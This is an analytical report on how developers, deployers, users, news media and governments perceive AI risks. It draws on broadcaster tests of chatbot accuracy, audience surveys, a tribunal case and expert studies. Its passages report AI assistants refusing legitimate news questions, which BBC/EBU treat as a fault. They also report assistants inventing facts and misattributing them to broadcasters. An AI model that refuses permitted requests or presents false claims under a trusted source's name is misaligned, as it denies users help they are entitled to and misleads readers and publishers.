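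It may also have been reciprocity, depending on how strictly one reads the definition. On a strict reading, each actor has to treat the other as the risk object. The public accounts suggest that officials were worried about foreigners using a powerful model with a gap in its safeguards, not that they saw Anthropic itself as the threat. DW reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, so it was probably concerned about a class of models rather than one company.

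EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026) quotes a statement in which Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a process that was set out in law, transparent, fair, clear and "grounded in technical facts". This implies that Anthropic feared an order made without such a process, rather than the government's power as such. On the strict reading, the evidence for reciprocity is therefore weak on both sides.

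Von Scheve and Lange also describe reciprocity more loosely, as one party's actions becoming the other party's risk object. In their interviews, bankers feared regulation at least as much as regulators. On this looser reading, the withdrawal was a case of reciprocity, because Anthropic's release threatened what officials wanted to protect and the officials' order threatened Anthropic's business. This reading fits the German evidence better, but it makes reciprocity much more common. Almost any regulator and a firm it regulates would qualify, as long as the firm can break a rule and the regulator can enforce one.

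Once the models were offline, the shutdown was a loss to Anthropic rather than a risk. But another order was still possible, and developers had little guidance on how to avoid one. According to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, it was not immediately clear when the government lifted the controls which changes or assurances had persuaded it. The risk manager at the German savings bank similarly complained that he could accept the authority's power over his bank but couldn't tell what would satisfy it.

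This kind of uncertainty can lead companies to take precautions against orders that nobody has issued. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need internal controls based on users' nationality. If an American employer followed this advice cautiously, an engineer with an Indian passport could lose a tool that her colleagues still use, even if she had no dispute with the government and her employer wanted her to have it.

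Describing the episode as a conflict of interest between national security and Anthropic's sales would probably leave her out. It would also leave out how much the two sides agreed on, since Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models and objected to how it had done so. The concept of entanglement covers the engineer and the firm in Ohio, but it can't be used to judge whether the order was justified. That depends on how easily people could use the method Amazon's researchers had found, and how much damage they could then have done with the model.

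## Hallucination as seen by developers, deployers, end-users and news media

Hallucinations happen every day, while a government order that takes two AI models offline is rare, so far more people have had a chance to decide what bothers them about a hallucination. In February 2025, five researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, used hallucination as their example when they applied the relational theory to AI, in about a page of an appendix to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*. Their main claim is that a false answer poses different risks to the developer of the model, the business that deploys it, the person who reads the answer and the news media. That claim is worth testing, although their account contains several mistakes.

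### Why the Berkeley researchers gave up on a single list

The Berkeley report is mainly about when a developer should refuse to build or release a model. To answer that question, Raman and colleagues first tried to combine the existing lists of AI risks into one, but found that countries, industries and academic disciplines sorted AI harms in different ways.

They abandoned the search for a universal taxonomy and settled for eight categories, including cyberattacks, deception, discrimination and loss of human oversight. They still think a standard list would make it easier to compare risk reports, but they want it to reflect how the countries, cultures and organisations that use it view risk. The relational theory supports this, because if a risk depends on what somebody values, groups with different values will draw up different lists, and a merged list may leave out what one group wanted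 to protect.

The comparison of policy documents doesn't support this argument very well. It covers an American risk framework, the EU's AI Act and an international scientific report led by the UK. Its conclusion is that all three list similar harms under different names, and a glossary could resolve that difference in terminology.

The history of their own report is better evidence. A draft from November 2024 covered only malicious uses of advanced AI capabilities. In December the researchers held a workshop with people from universities, industry, civil society and government, and the EU published a new draft of its code of practice for AI models. The researchers then added slower harms, such as large-scale discrimination and economic losses from automation. AI can't have changed much in those weeks, but the researchers had heard from more people about what was worth protecting.

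### Mistakes in the example

The appendix first lists risk objects, "objects of risk" and risk actors. Its "objects of risk" are loss of life, damage to property and infrastructure, and socioeconomic losses, which are harms rather than valued things. The difference matters because a harm like "loss of trust in social institutions" can be deserved, as when a newspaper prints made-up stories and loses its readers' trust. The report's definition of an intolerable risk makes a similar mistake by listing inequality and economic loss, alongside public safety and human rights, as things that could suffer severe harm.

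The researchers then describe how four parties may see hallucination. Developers may see it as an obstacle to people adopting the model and a problem for their brand. This part follows the theory, with hallucination as the risk object and adoption and the brand as the objects at risk.

The "object of risk" listed for deployers is the developer's secrecy about its training data, which makes it harder for them to fine-tune the model, or train it further for a particular job. But the secrecy is a source of harm to deployers, not something they value and fear losing, so it belongs with the risk objects. The developer is the party most likely to see it as an object at risk, since it may want to keep its training data from rivals.

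For end-users, the researchers name over-reliance on the model's output as the object at risk. But an object at risk is something people value, and nobody values over-reliance. It belongs in the relationship of risk because it is one of the conditions under which a false answer does damage. The object at risk could instead be the user's ability to judge for herself, which she may lose if she lets a chatbot do her thinking. But a chatbot that never made a mistake could cause that loss just as easily, so this would not be a worry about hallucination.

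For media institutions, the harm is the "irreparable poisoning" of the information landscape or a loss of trust in social institutions. The objects at risk are accurate public information and that trust.

The appendix also misplaces a quotation. Raman and colleagues quote a sentence by von Scheve and Lange on the difference between a risk and a danger, and introduce it as a comment on how risk actors relate to one another in a network. In the original paper, the sentence is in the introduction and summarises Luhmann. Von Scheve and Lange discuss networks later in the paper, where they expect entanglement between only two parties to be the exception, because one actor can be a risk object for several others, each with something different to lose.

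Luhmann's distinction could still have improved the example. If a chatbot attributes an invented story to a broadcaster, the broadcaster faces a danger because it made no decision in the matter, whereas a user who chose to rely on the chatbot has, at least in part, taken a risk. The Berkeley researchers instead illustrate the quotation with the different levels of risk that developers and others consider tolerable. This is a different kind of disagreement, since two parties can fear the same harm to the same thing but differ on how much of it they would accept.

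The label "risk actor" appears to be the Berkeley researchers' own. They print it in bold beside "risk objects" and "objects at risk", so a reader might assume that all three terms come from the earlier theory, but von Scheve and Lange use just "actors" in the body of their paper. The label is convenient, but it covers both those who cause a risk and those who bear it. The Berkeley list of risk actors also differs from the hallucination example, since it names governments and leaves out the media.

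### A corrected version

The table below keeps the four parties and the parts of the Berkeley account that fit the theory. The appendix doesn't spell out the causal links or remedies, so most of the last two columns is a reconstruction.

| Party | Risk object | Object at risk | How the harm could happen | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | False answers from its model | Sales and reputation | Customers notice the errors and leave | Train the model to make fewer errors and to admit doubt |
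| Deployer | A model with undisclosed training data | The reliability of its own product | The deployer can't tell where the model is weak, so its product gives customers false answers | Disclosure by the developer, and tests on the deployer's own tasks |
| End-user | A false answer | The user's money, health or work | The user believes the answer and acts on it | Warnings, links to sources and a habit of checking |
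| News media | False answers about the news | Accurate public information and trust in institutions | Many people believe false reports, or stop believing true ones | Accurate citation, outside monitoring and regulation |

A single hallucination can affect developers, deployers, end-users and news media in different ways. The Express Tribune (2025) reported that Google's Gemini misstated changes to a law on disposable vapes when journalists tested AI assistants in 2025. The error brought Google bad publicity. If a wholesaler had built the same model into its ordering site, it might have given hundreds of shops the wrong rule. A shopkeeper who believed the answer might have stocked something illegal and paid a fine. A broadcaster might have found itself cited as the source.

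A remedy for one party may do nothing for another. A notice under the answer warning that AI can make mistakes could save the shopkeeper from a fine and the developer from a complaint, but it would not help the broadcaster, whose name would still appear in the answer.

The Berkeley report presents the example as what each party "may" perceive and cites no statement by any of them. Establishing whether they see hallucination this way would take evidence from surveys, tests and the parties' own words.

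### The broadcasters' test

The journalists who caught the vaping error were taking part in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. In the study, 22 public service media organisations in 18 countries tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. In late May and early June 2025, they asked the free version of each assistant 30 questions that had come from audiences. Journalists then rated the answers on accuracy, sourcing, context, separation of opinion from fact, and editorialising, which means adding a slant that the cited source did not have. For each criterion, they recorded no issues, some issues or significant issues.

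Of the 2,709 answers they rated, 45% had at least one significant issue and 81% had an issue of some kind. Sourcing was the most common significant issue (31% of answers), followed by accuracy (20%) and context (14%). Gemini did much worse than the others, with significant issues in 76% of its answers, compared with 37% for Copilot, 36% for ChatGPT and 30% for Perplexity. Without Gemini, the overall rate of significant issues would have been about 34%.

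Hallucination accounts for only part of the 45%. According to the EBU's page about its study, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the accuracy problems included outdated as well as invented information. ChatGPT, for instance, named Pope Francis as the current pope after he had died. The journalists also counted a missing source as a sourcing issue, so even a true answer could have one. A reader who only wanted the fact might not mind the missing source, but the broadcaster that had reported it probably would.

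The results varied widely by type of question. Excluding sourcing issues, the journalists found significant issues in 48% of answers about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war and 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake, but only 9% of answers about how many countries were hosting the 2026 football World Cup. Users can't learn about this variation from a general warning that AI makes mistakes. Someone who tests an assistant on a few simple facts may then place too much trust in its account of a recent disaster.

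Assistants also refused to answer only 17 times across all 3,113 questions, including some that broadcasters added themselves. That is about 0.5%, down from 3% in an earlier BBC study. A developer worried about adoption has a reason to avoid refusals, because people may drop an assistant that keeps saying it doesn't know. In their toolkit for developers, BBC/EBU also list refusing a legitimate news question as a fault, along with an over-confident tone.

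The test has limits. The journalists who judged the answers worked for organisations with an interest in the result. Each question also began with a request to use the broadcaster's material where possible. Few ordinary users would add that, and it may have led assistants to credit the broadcaster with things it never reported. The results also describe free products from mid-2025. On the BBC's own questions, the share of answers with significant issues had already fallen from 51% to 37% between its two rounds. The EBU hoped to continue the research on a rolling basis, but Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still cited the October 2025 figures in July 2026.

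Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that the company Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error. The fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) asked several models about fake content and false claims circulating online. Some models repeated misinformation that Full Fact had already corrected.

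NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, got a more favourable result in August 2026. Huo (2026) reports in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* that they wrote queries based on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked these stories, and did so better than search engines, although the AI summaries above search results fared worse. In this test, the risk object was foreign propaganda and the chatbot was a possible protection against it. Defenders of antibacterial silver similarly credited it with reducing risk. It can be reasonable to see a chatbot as a risk object or as a protection, since it may invent a quotation in one answer and correct propaganda in the next. A person who gives it up also has to get the news from somewhere else.

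### What the broadcasters want to protect

The Berkeley account of the media is partly right, because the broadcasters do present false answers as a threat to the public. They say that informed debate in democratic societies depends on accuracy, and they worry that many people trust assistants that are not yet reliable.

News organisations also worry about losing trust and readers. Pete Archer of the BBC and Jean Philip De Tender of the EBU, who wrote the foreword to the BBC/EBU study, warn of a great "reputational risk for media companies", even when only the assistant is to blame. They cite a survey in which 42% of adults said they would trust the original news source less if an AI summary contained errors. The *Financial Times* had reported a fall of 25% to 30% in readers arriving through search, and Archer and De Tender suspect that people who get an answer from an assistant don't go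 on to the source.

One case from the study raises both the public and the private worry. Radio France asked Gemini whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute. Gemini quoted a satirical radio segment, including a lewd joke, as if it were news. It named Radio France as the source but linked to a video from the *Telegraph*, a British newspaper, that contained none of the information. The journalist who reviewed the answer objected that the chatbot was conveying false information in Radio France's name. A user misled by this answer has a poorer understanding of a public event, and Radio France looks careless or crude. These harms are separate, because the same false answer without a named source would have misinformed the user just as much without harming Radio France's reputation.

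So the media have several objects at risk, and two of them, reputation and audience, closely resemble what the Berkeley researchers assigned to developers. The broadcasters' demands reflect this mix of objects. They want developers to reduce errors and publish error rates for each language and market, which would mainly serve the public. They also want control over whether assistants use their work, and they want regulators to consider making public service content easier to find. An assistant could meet this last demand and still get the facts wrong. EBU (2025) adds that its members are pressing regulators to enforce existing laws on information integrity, digital services and media pluralism. The EBU has also joined other media groups in a campaign called "Facts In: Facts Out", according to the German broadcaster DW.

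By July 2026 the EBU was describing the problem more broadly. At an event in Geneva, its representative Luis Jiménez complained that AI companies were placing themselves between newsrooms and audiences and hiding the bylines and editorial principles by which people judge journalism. Here the risk object is the assistant's position between the newsroom and the reader, which better accuracy would not change. Advanced Television reports his remarks alongside Reuters Institute figures showing that overall trust in news had fallen to 37%, the lowest since 2015, and that 10% of people used chatbots for news. These figures fit the Berkeley researchers' fear about lost trust, but they don't show that chatbots caused the fall. Trust could have declined for other reasons, and people who already distrusted the news may have been readier to try a chatbot.

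There is little support for the word "irreparable" in the Berkeley account. The broadcasters recorded some improvement themselves and are asking for repairs. They also published a toolkit for fixing the damage, which they would have had little reason to do if they thought it was permanent.

The BBC is also a deployer, so it belongs in another row of the table as well. In its first study of AI assistants, the BBC said that it uses AI to subtitle programmes and translate news articles, and that it was exploring a personal tutor for students. If its translation software invented a sentence, the false statement would appear in a BBC article, and the BBC could hardly blame another organisation's chatbot for the error.

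### Readers who trust, check and blame

The Berkeley researchers think an end-user's risk depends more on behaviour than on the model. BBC/Ipsos' *Audience Use and Perceptions of AI Assistants for News* (2025), a study of British audiences, gives this some support. The research company Ipsos surveyed 2,000 people aged 16 to 75 in May 2025 and measured how quickly they agreed or disagreed with some statements, to separate instinctive views from considered ones. It also held six online workshops in which 36 people saw real AI news summaries with errors in them.

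Just over a third of the adults surveyed, and half of those under 35, said they trusted AI to produce accurate summaries. One man in the workshops said that you expect people to make mistakes, but expect AI to "give out the right answer no matter what". In the survey, 64% instinctively agreed that it is important to watch out for errors in AI content, but only 38% instinctively said they would question an AI summary.

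This gap suggests over-reliance but doesn't measure it. The survey recorded what people said, and a person can sensibly think errors matter without questioning every summary. To measure over-reliance, researchers would have to give people true and false answers and see how often they acted on the false ones.

End-users may also be unable to draw the link themselves, because a person who believes a false answer sees no risk in it. "Over-reliance" is usually an outsider's description, and here it came from the Berkeley researchers, who put it in the end-user's row. When the workshop participants learned that a summary contained an error, many reacted with disbelief and felt let down, which sounds more like a complaint about the product than an admission of carelessness. But some did blame their own habits. One man said that people promise to be cautious, but "most of us skim and don't notice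 small errors".

After people learned that AI summaries may contain mistakes, the share who instinctively disagreed that they trust AI to summarise news for them rose by 11 percentage points. About 45% said they would be less likely to ask AI about the news in future. These intentions may not last, as Ipsos found that some participants went back to skimming when a later summary seemed free of errors and cited familiar names.

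Others may not mind the errors. Reeves (2026), in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to the links. Not checking may be careless, or it may be a reasonable way to save time. A person who wants to know whether a film is worth seeing loses little if the answer is wrong, so checking it could be more trouble than the error. The same habit could be dangerous for someone asking how two medicines interact. Whether someone relies on a chatbot too much therefore depends on what she has at stake, which the Berkeley example leaves out for end-users.

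Many users also share the worry that the Berkeley researchers attribute to the media. Ipsos' *Generative AI and Audiences* found that half of UK adults believe AI will make online disinformation worse. In the earlier survey, 54% were instinctively concerned about AI's effect on the future of journalism. A person can fear both acting on a false answer and living among people who believe false answers.

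Users disagree about who should fix the problem. Ipsos found that 36% thought AI providers should ensure that answers are accurate, 31% chose the government or regulators, and 23% said news providers should take responsibility for content associated with their name. When Ipsos asked who was at fault for an error, 20% blamed the technology, 18% the company behind it, and 13% the news provider. A woman in the workshops could see how a summary might make people distrust the BBC, and thought this was "not really fair for them".

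Whom workshop participants blamed also depended on the kind of error. They tended to blame the AI for a wrong date, but were more inclined to suspect the outlet whose name was on the story if the mistake changed its meaning. The most serious errors therefore harm the outlet most, even though it didn't make them.

### Developers' replies

The Berkeley researchers' account of developers is plausible, but there is little public evidence for it. The Express Tribune notes that OpenAI and Microsoft have called hallucination an issue they are trying to resolve, but a company could say that whether it was worried about its brand, its users or both. Perplexity says on its website that one of its research modes scores 93.9% for factuality. Advertising the figure suggests that Perplexity expects accuracy to attract customers, which fits the Berkeley account a little better.

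Perplexity's figure and the broadcasters' finding of significant issues in 30% of its answers could both be right. Perplexity was describing only the factual accuracy of a special research mode, while the broadcasters tested the free product and also judged sources, context and tone. A customer who read only Perplexity's figure would have a very different idea of the product from a journalist who read only the broadcasters' finding.

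OpenAI responded to the BBC's first study by describing how ChatGPT helps publishers. Computing's *BBC releases damning research into AI news accuracy* quotes a spokesperson as saying that the company helps 300 million weekly users find quality content through summaries, quotes, links and attribution, and that it had worked with partners to make citations more accurate. OpenAI thus accepted, at least publicly, that publishers' interest in proper credit is worth protecting. It disagreed with the BBC about ChatGPT's effect on publishers, describing the product as a source of readers while the BBC saw it as damaging to its reputation.

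Developers' safety policies may be better evidence of what they fear than their statements to the press, which are weak evidence because companies have reputations to protect. Raman and colleagues summarise the frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind used in 2023 and 2024 to decide when a model was too dangerous to release. All three covered weapons, hacking and models acting autonomously, and OpenAI's also covered persuasion. The summary mentions no tier for ordinary false answers. This fits the idea that developers treated hallucination mainly as a matter of product quality, a fault they could work hard to fix without considering it a reason to stop a release.

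### A deployer before a tribunal

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, decided in February 2024, a customer had asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. It wrongly told him that he could apply for the discount after buying his ticket. Air Canada, the chatbot's deployer, argued that it was not liable for the answer and that he could have found the correct rule on a page the chatbot had linked to. A tribunal in British Columbia disagreed and ordered the airline to pay him C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

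The airline was defending its money and tried to blame the harm first on the chatbot and then on a customer who had not checked. The second defence shows how a deployer might use the Berkeley researchers' end-user row, by calling the problem over-reliance and so making it the customer's fault. Undisclosed training data played no part in this argument.

A single case about a small sum can't establish what deployers usually fear, and the Berkeley account may describe some of them well. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on its own records has good reason to ask what the model was trained on before, and it could make good use of a list of that data. An airline that buys a finished chatbot is also a deployer, but it may never think about the training data and couldn't do much with a list of it.

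The broadcasters' figures also suggest that training data is only part of a deployer's problem. Microsoft's Copilot and ChatGPT both ran on OpenAI's models, but the journalists found significant sourcing issues in 15% of Copilot's answers and 24% of ChatGPT's. The comparison is rough because the two products may have used different versions of the models. But a company that builds an assistant also decides how the assistant searches the web and shows its sources, and can improve both without knowing what the developer trained the model on.

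### A trusted name on a false answer

The clearest connection between the four parties is that each has a use for citations. Broadcasters want prominent links to their work, in an agreed format. Developers can provide these fairly easily and point to them when publishers complain. Deployers can argue, as Air Canada did, that a link gave the customer the means to check the answer. Users can follow the links to find out whether an answer is true.

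Most users apparently don't follow the link to the source. Ipsos found that people scan a summary for dates, figures and familiar names, and accept it more readily when they find them. Reeves (2026), in *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands*, similarly reports that trust in an AI answer depends on the news brands it cites. A reader who doesn't click treats a broadcaster's name as a guarantee of the answer, though the broadcaster never gave one. Von Scheve and Lange point out that actors can become risk objects for one another without dealing with each other directly. A broadcaster and the reader of a chatbot's answer are in this position, because the broadcaster's name makes the reader more likely to believe a false answer, and the reader may blame the broadcaster after learning it was false.

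More prominent citations could therefore make things worse for both of them if the cited page doesn't support the answer. The broadcasters found significant sourcing issues in almost a third of the answers they tested, so this was a real possibility with the assistants of 2025. A developer that wanted to help would need to check that the source supports the answer before displaying the source's name more prominently.

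## Does a party's role predict what it sees as the risk?

People in the same role may worry about different things, although a table with one row each for developers, deployers, end-users and news media implies that everyone in a row shares the same concern. The British audience survey gives some evidence of this, since users disagreed about who should fix false answers. A developer's engineers and sales staff may also disagree about what is wrong with those answers.

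The claim to test is that parties in different positions identify different AI risks because of those positions. This is stronger than saying that people disagree about AI. If developers and end-users were both split evenly between those who most feared job losses and those who most feared cyberattacks, people would disagree, but knowing someone's role wouldn't help you guess which they feared most.

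One measure of how much a role reveals is the share of variance it explains:

share explained = variance between the group averages / total variance among individuals

Suppose equal numbers of developers and end-users rate the risk of losing privacy from 1 to 5. Developers average 3 and end-users average 4, with a standard deviation of 1 inside each group. Each average is half a point from the overall mean of 3.5, so the variance between the groups is 0.5² = 0.25. Adding the variance of 1 within the groups gives a total of 1.25, so role explains 0.25/1.25, or 20%, of the variance. The other 80% comes from disagreement among people with the same role.

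Even if role predicted a large share of the variation in what parties see as the risk, that wouldn't establish that role causes the variation. Developers might differ from end-users in what they know, how they vote and where they live, and some may have become developers because AI never worried them.

### The weak record of cultural types

Douglas and Wildavsky's cultural theory also predicted people's fears from their place in society. Karl Dake later turned it into a questionnaire that scores people on attitudes such as egalitarianism, individualism and support for hierarchy. An individualist, for example, is expected to agree that people with more ability should earn more.

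Sjöberg (1998), in *World Views, Political Attitudes and Risk Perception*, gave Dake's questionnaire to 141 members of a church organisation in Fresno, California, and asked them to rate 51 technological and environmental risks. Their cultural scores explained an average of 3.4% of the variance in these ratings, and explained 9.3% for 36 broader worries about society, such as crime and the national debt. Earlier studies, mostly European, had found about 5%.

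3.4% is a small share of the variance. If two groups of equal size differed by that much, and their ratings followed bell curves with the same spread, a random member of the more worried group would give a higher rating than a random member of the other about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups didn't differ.

The questionnaire still predicted risk perceptions poorly in larger samples. Brenot, Bonnefous and Marris (1998), in *Testing the Cultural Theory of Risk in France*, interviewed 1,022 people and found that cultural scores explained at most 6% of the variance in how they saw any of 20 risks. Marris, Langford and O'Riordan (1998), in *A Quantitative Test of the Cultural Theory of Risk Perceptions*, surveyed 129 residents of Norwich, England, and found that the qualities people saw in a risk explained far more of the variance in their risk perceptions than their cultural scores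 did. That comparison is a little unfair to cultural theory, because calling a risk dreadful is already close to calling it large.

Sjöberg concluded that cultural theory "simply is wrong". Brenot and colleagues were more careful, noting that they had tested Dake's questionnaire rather than the theory. Critics had objected that the questionnaire measures individuals' attitudes outside any social setting, whereas Douglas was interested in how institutions direct attention. A job places a person inside an institution, so roles might predict fears better than attitudes do. *Cultural Cognition as a Conception of the Cultural Theory of Risk* describes a later attempt to repair the research, with new measures of people's outlooks and more attention to the psychology linking those outlooks to beliefs about danger.

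Sorting people by role may still have the same weakness as sorting them by cultural type. Von Scheve and Lange report that critics thought the cultural types too coarse to explain risk perception reliably. "Developer" and "end-user" are coarse types too, since an end-user may be a surgeon or a twelve-year-old doing homework.

In Sjöberg's data, the best predictor of how highly someone rated one risk was how highly they rated all the others. Together with trust and general dissatisfaction, this tendency explained 48% of the variance in the risk ratings, and adding the cultural scores raised the figure by less than one percentage point. So some people are generally more worried about risks than others are. If end-users rated every AI risk one point higher than developers did, they would be more worried about the same risks.

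The one exception to the weak results is a study of American elites by Rothman and Lichter, which Sjöberg mentions. The elites ranged from the military to liberal media leaders, and two ideological scales explained more than 40% of the variance in the perceived risk of nuclear power plants. Professional groups can evidently differ much more from each other than members of one church do. But the scales measured politics, and if the survey had recorded only occupations, researchers might have attributed the difference to people's jobs.

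### What experts think each party stands to lose

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked experts to assess 24 kinds of AI risk for seven kinds of actor. They ran a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and may then revise their answers. The study ran for three rounds between September and November 2025. It began with 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 completed all three rounds.

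The seven actors were developers of general-purpose AI, developers of specialised AI, deployers, infrastructure providers, governance actors such as regulators, users, and "affected stakeholders", who feel the effects of AI but may not use it. The experts rated how vulnerable each actor was to each risk, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely). They used a similar scale for responsibility, which covered an actor's part in causing the risk and its obligation and ability to deal with it.

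Experts rated users and affected stakeholders as the most vulnerable, with median ratings of 4 or 5 for nearly every risk. They rated infrastructure providers, which supply computing power and data, as the least vulnerable, with a median of 2 for most risks. General-purpose developers typically received 3 or 4, because experts thought these developers could face lawsuits, regulation and damage to their reputations.

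Experts' ratings of responsibility for protecting people from these risks followed almost the opposite pattern. General-purpose developers and governance actors received median scores of 4 or 5 for most risks, while affected stakeholders, who had the most to lose, received 2 or 3.

These ratings support the idea that roles differ in exposure. They can't show that people in those roles see different risks, because the experts judged every party's position rather than each party judging its own. Even an expert who had been harmed by an AI system would have answered as an expert. Panel members needed at least two years' relevant professional experience or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. Of the 227 who gave their type of employer, 102 worked at universities and nine at companies building the most advanced AI.

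A party can easily be exposed to a risk without perceiving it. One panellist wrote that a bank is highly vulnerable to AI bias, but that the person who doesn't get the loan is extremely vulnerable. That person may not know that an algorithm was involved, in which case she is at the top of the vulnerability scale but has identified no risk.

The panel's answers also give some indication of how much people in a similar position disagree. Saeri and colleagues asked every expert to pick the three risks that worried them most over the next five years. The most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks, which 26.8% of the experts picked. That is more than the 12.5% or so expected if each expert had picked three risks at random, but nearly three-quarters of the panel did not pick it.

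The experts also disagreed about blame. One argued that users should bear more responsibility for discrimination than general-purpose developers, comparing this to knife crime, where holding knife-makers responsible would only produce blunt knives. Another compared AI to social media and thought it was best to intervene with "upstream" actors. The experts agreed mainly on extreme ratings. They reached the study's threshold for consensus on 81% of the cases with a median rating of "extremely vulnerable", but on only 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable".

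### AI welfare and the severity scale

One of the 24 risks was "AI welfare and rights", which concerns how people treat AI systems that might be sentient. The experts had to rate its severity on a scale covering ten areas of harm, including deaths, financial loss, environmental damage and loss of privacy. None of these areas covered harm to AI systems.

Saeri and colleagues told the experts to use the human and civil rights column and adapt it to AI systems where appropriate. The experts found this difficult. In that column, a catastrophe means a global collapse of human rights affecting millions of people, and the equivalent isn't obvious for software that someone can quickly copy a million times.

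The scale had fixed the possible objects at risk before anyone answered. Some experts wrote about the AI systems themselves. One was almost certain that these systems can't suffer, but thought that if they could, people might instantly cause far more suffering than all factory farming ever had. Another expected harm mainly from people making bad decisions because they wrongly believe AI has feelings. For this expert, the object at risk was human society, and the risk object was concern for AI welfare. Two experts could therefore give the same number on the scale while disagreeing about what was in danger.

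The other scales had the same problem. The list of actors contained only people and institutions, so experts could not rate an AI system as vulnerable. They also disagreed about whether they were assigning responsibility for harm to AI systems or to humans. Saeri and colleagues left AI welfare out of their main figures and warned readers not to take its low ratings as a judgement that the risk is unimportant. They also said the study probably undercounts risks to animals for the same reason.

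Researchers could make this mistake with more ordinary harms too. Suppose a survey about facial recognition asked Uber's managers and drivers to rate only fraud, data theft and danger to passengers. Drivers would have no way to report the loss of a day's work, so the two groups might give similar ratings, and the researchers might conclude that role makes no difference.

### News outlets with the same role and different worries

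Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, analysed news articles instead of asking people fixed questions. They collected English-language articles published between January 2022 and October 2024 in the United States, the United Kingdom, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. They used OpenAI's language model GPT-4o to identify harms in the text and sort them into seven categories of risk, which produced 36,793 descriptions of harm from 12,385 articles. When they checked the sorting against 300 examples they had labelled by hand, the model scored 0.90 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

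The outlets in the sample are all news organisations, but the risks they covered varied by country, which suggests that role alone does not determine what a party sees as the risk. Social, economic and environmental risks appeared in 44.6% of the South African articles but only 25.1% of the Israeli ones. Discrimination and toxic content appeared in 25.9% of the articles from Israel and 15.5% of those from India. The misuse of AI by malicious actors appeared most often in articles from Australia (38.6%) and least often in those from the United States (31.1%). Privacy and security was the only category without a statistically significant difference between countries.

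Within the United States, the risks that outlets covered varied with their political leaning. Allaham and colleagues sorted 7,893 articles using an independent website's ratings of the outlets' bias. Discrimination and toxic content appeared in 36.1% of articles from right-leaning outlets and 24.9% of those from left-leaning ones, compared with 20.2% of American articles overall. Right-leaning outlets covered social, economic and environmental risks less often (25.7%), while outlets just right of centre covered them most often (40.2%). Left- and right-leaning outlets covered misinformation at almost the same rate.

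These results are statistically significant, but that doesn't make them large. The study reports a chi-square statistic for each category, which grows as the counts depart from what one would expect if leaning made no difference. Dividing it by the number of articles gives the share of variance explained in whether an article mentions the risk. For discrimination, where the political differences were greatest, this is

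116.52 / 7,893 ≈ 0.015

or about 1.5%. For country and social, economic and environmental risks, the same calculation gives 54.76/12,385, or about 0.4%. The first figure is small partly because fewer than 6% of the American articles came from right-leaning outlets, so even a wide gap between them and the rest adds little to the total. Still, anyone who knew an outlet's politics would have only a slightly better chance of guessing which risks a particular article covered.

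In their articles on discrimination, right-leaning outlets wrote about an image generator that portrayed America's founding fathers as people of colour and about chatbots biased against conservatives. Left-leaning outlets wrote about mortgage software that discriminated against applicants of colour and about a pregnant woman whom police wrongly arrested after a facial recognition error. Both groups covered discrimination, but they wanted to protect different people. Comparing only the number of articles in each category can therefore miss the differences that the relational theory is about, which were clearer in the articles' wording.

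The study has other weaknesses as evidence about what news organisations fear. It includes only free articles, because the researchers could not get past paywalls. Its significance tests treat articles as independent, although hundreds may come from one newsroom with the same editors. An article about job losses may report a trade union's fears without showing what worries the newspaper. The broadcasters who tested AI assistants were defending their own reputations and audiences, which their ordinary coverage of AI probably seldom discusses.

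### Experts and the public

Surveys measure people's own views more directly. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, asked 1,110 members of the public and 119 academic AI experts to rate short statements about what AI might do. The 71 statements ranged from "AI creates many jobs" to "AI considers humans as a threat". To cover society broadly, the researchers used Luhmann's division of society into economy, law, science, politics, religion and education. Each person rated 15 randomly selected statements for likelihood, risk, benefit and overall value.

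The experts expected more of these things to happen, saw less risk and more benefit in them, and felt more positive about them. Risk also counted for less, relative to benefit, in the experts' overall judgements than in the public's. So an expert and a member of the public might agree that an AI doctor carries a moderate risk and still disagree about whether to welcome it.

Most of this is a difference in how much risk people see. The groups also differed somewhat in which risks they saw, since they agreed more on some statements than on others. Their ratings were close on AI diagnosing diseases and on criminals using AI, but further apart on AI deciding legal cases and making political decisions. This may be because the public was thinking of being judged by a machine while the experts were thinking of building one. The ratings can't confirm this, because nobody had to name what they wanted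 to protect.

Comparisons of single statements are also rough. With 119 experts rating 15 statements each, an average statement received about 119 × 15/71 ≈ 25 expert ratings. The margin of error on an average of 25 ratings is about 0.4 standard deviations either way, which is larger than the difference between groups in the earlier example of 3.4% explained variance. The overall gap is much more reliable than any claim about one statement because it draws on all of them.

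Brauner and colleagues describe experts as the people who shape AI and the public as those who use it or feel its effects. But an academic who studies AI doesn't necessarily train models for a company, and she probably uses chatbots too, so her answers are weak evidence about organisations that develop AI products to sell. The paper also mentions interviews by Jensen and colleagues with 25 members of the American public and 20 AI experts. Both groups worried about opaque systems, profit-driven development and growing inequality, and both wanted human oversight where the stakes are high.

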